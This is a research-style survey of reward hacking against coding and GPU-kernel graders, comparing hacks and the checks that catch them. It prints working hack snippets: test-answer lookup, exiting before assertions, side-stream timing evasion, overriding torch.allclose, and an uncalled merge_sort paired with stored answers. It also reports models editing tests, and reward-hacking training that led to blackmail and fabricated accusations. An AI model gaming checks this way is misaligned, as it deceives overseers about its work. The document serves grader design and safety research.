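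The result that transfers most directly is that hacking was more common on harder tasks. On a training set where the model initially solved 20% of the problems, every unmonitored run ended in hacking. On an easier set, where it initially solved 49%, 60% of runs did, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. This matches the group of eight, in which the hack's advantage shrinks as honest attempts succeed more often. iCoder's training began mainly with tasks the model solved at least half the time and gradually moved to harder ones. This was meant to keep the reward informative, but it should also have made shortcuts less attractive early on.

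These experiments used one small model that did not write out its reasoning, and a hack that is easy to label. None of the interventions removed the hacking completely without some loss of performance.

One approach avoids the problem of evasion by not using a detector. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* penalizes changes to the model's token predictions on the prompt during training, but not changes to its predictions on the answer. On three tasks, this kept hacking below 3% without changing the reward, while ordinary training reached up to 100%. For kernels, the penalty would have to work against a reward that still gives full credit for a kernel that is never called. It would therefore more naturally supplement a launch check than replace it, since a launch check detects uncalled kernels precisely and with little compute.

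## How does it compare with other ways of gaming a coding reward?

Most other ways of gaming a coding reward give the grader a false result for correctness or speed. When a program defines the required component but calls a working library function instead, the answer is correct and the running time is real, so the grader's only error is about which code produced the answer. Hidden tests, a common defence against cheating on coding tasks, therefore don't reveal it.

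### Hard-coded answers and edited tests

A program can pass a fixed set of tests by storing the expected answers. *EvilGenie* made this easy on purpose. Coding agents worked on 154 hard contest problems, each in a folder with the problem statement, a file for the solution, a test script and most of the test cases. The agents could read and change every file, so a solution could simply look up its answers. In outline:

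```python
cases = json.load(open("test_cases.json"))

def solve(text):
    for case in cases:
        if case["input"] == text:
            return case["output"]
```

An agent could also edit the test cases or the script until a wrong solution passed.

Hard-coding answers and modifying tests were both rare when the tests were sound. On 145 such problems, Codex with GPT-5 hard-coded answers to 0.7%, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.1%, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro to none, though Gemini modified a test file once. On the other nine problems, the tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem statement. Codex hard-coded answers to four of these, Claude Code to three and Gemini CLI to two. One of the nine asks for any pair of whole numbers that meets a condition, but for one input the tests accept only (20250126, 1), which an honest solution would almost never produce.

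### Exiting before the assertions run

An assertion is a line in a test that raises an error if the program's answer is wrong. If the solution ends the whole process first, no assertion can fail:

```python
def solve(x):
    sys.exit(0)
```

A program reports status 0 when it finishes normally, so a grader that checks only this status records a pass. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) left this loophole open in a set of coding tasks to study how a model that exploits it behaves elsewhere.

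Ending the process before the tests run is almost the reverse of leaving a kernel uncalled, because the tests are the code that never runs. Hidden assertions don't help if the grader runs them in the same way. The grader has to confirm that the tests finished, for example by calling the solution from a separate process that the solution can't end.

### Hiding work from the timer

A GPU takes its work from queues called streams. Operations in one stream run in order, but two streams can run at the same time. KernelBench's timer recorded its start and end on the main stream only, so a program could put its work in a second one:

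```python
start.record()                        # grader, on the main stream
with torch.cuda.stream(side_stream):
    y = kernel(x)                     # program, on a second stream
end.record()                          # grader, while the kernel still runs
```

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from AutoTriton's, reports that 82 of the 250 programs its model first produced ran work on extra streams that the timer didn't track. The programs appeared to run 18 times as fast as the references overall, although the computation itself was no faster. The team fixed the timing by making the main stream wait for all the others before the timer stops.

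GitHub users found another trick in the same project, called delayed evaluation. The program returns an object that looks like a tensor but only stores the inputs. The multiplication happens after the timer has stopped, when the grader compares the result with the reference. In the published example, the delayed operation is PyTorch's own `torch.matmul`, so the program contains no custom kernel, in addition to hiding its running time. Li and colleagues now check that the returned object is an ordinary tensor with allocated memory.

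### Stored results and altered graders

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *RealisticTritonBench*, list three groups of kernel hacks, which they take from another benchmark, SOL-ExecBench:

- **Concurrency:** moving work to other streams, threads or processes.
- **State and caching:** returning stored or delayed results, or behaving correctly only when the program detects a check.
- **Environment:** replacing the grader's timing or comparison functions, or silently lowering numerical precision to gain speed.

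CUDA-L1's model also produced a caching hack. The program stored each result under the memory address of its input, and returned the old result whenever a new input arrived at the same address. The old result was usually wrong, but in a few cases it was close enough to pass within the numerical tolerance. For the environment group, one line in the submitted file could be enough:

```python
torch.allclose = lambda *args, **kwargs: True
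```

If the grader runs in the same process and uses this function to compare outputs, it will now accept anything.

The layer normalization program that skips its work in training mode resembles the second group, since it behaves differently when timed than when checked. A kernel that is simply never called fits none of the three groups, because it doesn't tamper with the timer, the outputs or the grader.

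Huang and colleagues counter these hacks by testing kernels inside real software. Their 31 tasks come from accepted code changes in AI frameworks, and a separate client measures how long the whole system takes to respond. If the model supplies only the kernel and the framework launches it, the kernel can't go uncalled. But if the model also writes the Python function around the kernel, that function could call the library instead and still pass the accuracy tests. It would fail the latency test only if it made the system more than about 2% slower than the original developers' version does. This follows from the benchmark's design, but Huang and colleagues don't report such a case.

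The table below compares the hacks by the part of the score they falsify. The entries on hidden tests assume that the program's author can't read or edit those tests.

| Hack | False part of the score | Do hidden output tests reveal it? | A more direct check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard-coded answers | Correctness | Usually | Search for stored test answers |
| Edited tests | Correctness | Yes, if the solution is wrong | Compare the test files with the originals |
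| Exit before the assertions | Correctness | Only if the grader confirms that they ran | Run the solution in its own process |
| Extra GPU streams | Speed | No | Wait for every stream |
| Delayed evaluation | Speed | No | Inspect the result before stopping the timer |
| Results cached by address | Speed, and sometimes correctness | Sometimes | Put new values at the same address |
| Altered comparison function | Correctness | Only if they run outside the program's reach | Compare outputs in a separate process |
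| Uncalled component beside a library call | Neither | No | Launch tracing or substitution |

Hidden output tests therefore also miss timing hacks. A better timer can expose those hacks, but neither a better timer nor a better comparison of outputs will expose an uncalled component.

### The gap between visible and hidden scores

Hidden tests catch hard-coding because a stored answer is useless for a new input. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B solve contest problems in up to three turns. They showed it the first failing visible case after each failed turn and kept 12 test cases per problem hidden. In one set of runs, the model couldn't change the tests, and the prompt said that hard-coding was acceptable. In those runs, 16,340 shortcuts passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, and 150 passed both, so the hidden tests exposed about 99% of them.

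The gap also includes honest mistakes. In the same runs, the language model that labelled the data classified another 8,354 programs that had passed the visible tests as "honest but wrong". If all of them failed a hidden test, honest mistakes account for about a third of the gap. *EvilGenie* also reported false alarms of this kind, such as when a correct but slow solution ran out of time on a large hidden test case.

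Hidden tests can also miss a shortcut. Claude Code often wrote programs that solved small inputs by trying every possibility and used a fixed guess, such as 0, for large ones. In three cases, a similar heuristic passed every hidden test because the test cases were poorly distributed.

Reinforcement learning can make the gap very large. Jiang and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO on a reward for passing the visible tests, again with a prompt that allowed hard-coding. In one setting, 85% of the programs that passed were cheats and honest passes made up 8.3% of attempts, so about 56% of attempts passed the visible tests. Across their settings, only 3% to 6% of attempts were honest programs that also passed the hidden tests. A strong penalty from a monitor of the model's internal activations cut the share of cheats in that setting to about 5%. About 30% of attempts then passed the visible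 tests, and honest programs that also passed the hidden tests rose to 16% or 17% of attempts. The gap shrank from roughly 50 percentage points to 13 or 14, and most of what remained came from honest programs with errors.

A program that leaves its component unused and calls a correct library function instead shows no gap between visible and hidden test results, because the library is right on hidden inputs too. More such programs can make a model look better. Suppose 60 of 100 programs use genuine kernels and pass the visible tests, but six of them fail hidden tests because of rounding errors, which is a gap of six points. If training replaces half of the 60 with programs that call the library and leave their kernels unused, the gap falls to about three points, although the model now uses genuine kernels half as often.

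*HACKTRACE*'s definition of a successful hack has the same limitation. It requires a program to pass the visible tests and fail a hidden one, so a program that leaves the required component uncalled and makes a correct library call instead could never qualify. Jiang and colleagues also label attempted shortcuts, whether or not they succeed. That label could in principle cover uncalled components, but their categories are test tampering, hard-coded outputs, special-casing and evaluation bypass.

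The hacks also differ in the information they require. After their audit of fast kernels found four hacks, Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs and configuration from the prompt and regenerated those programs. None of the four hacks remained exploitable. Hiding the inputs makes sense for a program tailored to them, but it wouldn't stop a model from writing a kernel that is never called, because that requires no information about the inputs.

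### Combining the two

A program can use a stored answer for a test it recognizes and a library call for everything else. Suppose a task asks for a hand-written merge sort. The grader searches for a function with that name, compares the outputs, and rewards speed on one visible test. This invented program would do well:

```python
def merge_sort(a):                    # correct, but nothing calls it
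    ...

def solve(a):
    if len(a) == 100000 and a[:3] == [41, 7, 98]:
        return STORED_ANSWER          # copied from the visible test
    return sorted(a)                  # Python's built-in sort
```

The next table compares it with programs that use only one of the two hacks.

| Program | Visible test | Hidden tests | Speed on the visible test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored answer, and an empty list for any other input | Pass | Fail | Very fast |
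| Uncalled `merge_sort`, with `sorted` for every input | Pass | Pass | Same as `sorted` |
| Both hacks together | Pass | Pass | Very fast |

The library call returns the right answers on the hidden tests, so the gap between visible and hidden scores stays at zero. The stored answer makes the program faster than the library on the inputs used to measure speed. Timing the program on hidden inputs would expose the stored answer, since the speed would drop to that of `sorted`, but detecting the uncalled merge sort would still take tracing or substitution.

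GPT-5.5's ReLU program is the closest real example, but it checked only the shape of its input, so negative values exposed it. The sorting program also checks the first three numbers, which a random hidden list would almost never match.

### A strategy or a mistake?

A model may include a kernel it never calls in order to pass a check for one, or it may have made a mistake, such as omitting the launch. The reward is the same in both cases, but the remedy may differ. An error message may be enough to fix an omitted launch, whereas a model that is responding to the check may switch to a kernel that runs but does nothing useful.

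Four kinds of evidence could help to separate the two:

| Evidence | If it is a strategy | If it is a mistake | Results for uncalled kernels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated reasoning | Reasoning or comments mention passing the check | They treat the kernel as if it ran | None from the kernel projects above |
| Dependence on the check | Without the check, plain library calls take the place of uncalled kernels | Uncalled kernels stay as common | Indirect, from AutoTriton |
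| Frequency under reward | It rises while the hack pays | It doesn't follow the reward | Partial, from Dr. Kernel |
| Behaviour when told that the check is gone | The kernel disappears | Little changes | None from the kernel projects above |

AutoTriton's comparison of training with and without a linter counted only programs that lacked a kernel definition. It didn't count how many of the additional kernels defined with the linter were never called. That number would help show whether the model had mostly learned to write working kernels or just to pass the linter.

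Dr. Kernel-14B failed the launch check less and less often while programs with uncalled kernels earned no reward. This suggests that the behaviour responds to reward, but a penalty would also train away accidental mistakes. A rise in uncalled kernels while they still earned full reward would be stronger evidence of reward hacking.

A third possibility is that training reinforces an accidental pattern simply because it scores well, until the model produces it out of habit, whether or not a check exists. The habit would depend on the reward during training but not on what the prompt later says about the check. Comparing training runs can therefore show whether the reward produced the pattern, while telling a finished model that the check is gone can show whether the pattern still depends on what the model is told.

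Work on other hacks suggests how informative these tests are. In *HACKTRACE*, 93% of the cheating solutions in one analysis named the shortcut in a comment. This is unusually direct evidence, although the prompt had permitted the shortcut. The comments became much less common when Jiang and colleagues penalized programs with a classifier that looked at the words in the code. By step 240, the classifier missed 339 of 344 shortcuts in passing programs, and most of those it missed had no comments. A lack of comments is therefore weak evidence of a mistake if training has penalized telltale words.

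Changing the prompt also affected some hacks much more than others. When Jiang and colleagues removed the sentences that permitted hard-coding, the rate of hard-coding fell from about 22% to 0.9%. When the model could edit the tests, removing "by any means necessary" did not reduce shortcuts, which appeared in 16% of runs before the change and 19.5% after. These experiments changed what the prompt allowed rather than adding or removing a check, but they suggest that a result for one hack may not hold for another.

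In *EvilGenie*, agents hard-coded far more often when the tests rejected correct answers, which suggests that they were responding to the grader and not just making errors. A similar kernel experiment would give a model the same task with and without a text search in the grader, and count genuine kernels, uncalled kernels and plain library calls in each case.

### Does it spread to other misbehaviour?

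Training a model to exploit coding rewards can change how it behaves outside coding. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The system prompt hinted at two hacks, exiting before the assertions run and hard-coding the expected outputs, but not at leaving a component uncalled.

By the end of training, models that had learned the hacks used them almost every time. They also scored clearly higher on tests of misaligned behaviour, while models that never learned to hack showed no such increase. In one test, the model could use blackmail to stop the deployment of a system that would monitor it. In another, it could invent a compliance violation by a colleague to expand its own role.

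When the training prompt described reward hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to hack, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that hadn't learned to hack. Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the same view before the model learned to hack, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed approval of hacking when asked, but it was more misaligned after learning to hack, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. It also isn't settled whether the prompt reduces misalignment. Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit in the models tested.

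It is hard to say whether uncalled kernels would have similar effects. In this experiment, the prompt pointed to the hacks, and honest solutions couldn't pass the incorrect tests. By contrast, kernel tasks can be solved honestly, and some prompts allow the model to leave operators to the library. If the spread of misalignment depends on whether the model treats its behaviour as cheating, as the effect of the training prompt suggests, an uncalled kernel might cause more misalignment under a prompt that forbids library calls than under one that allows them. Training with each version of the prompt and then running the same misalignment tests would show whether it does.
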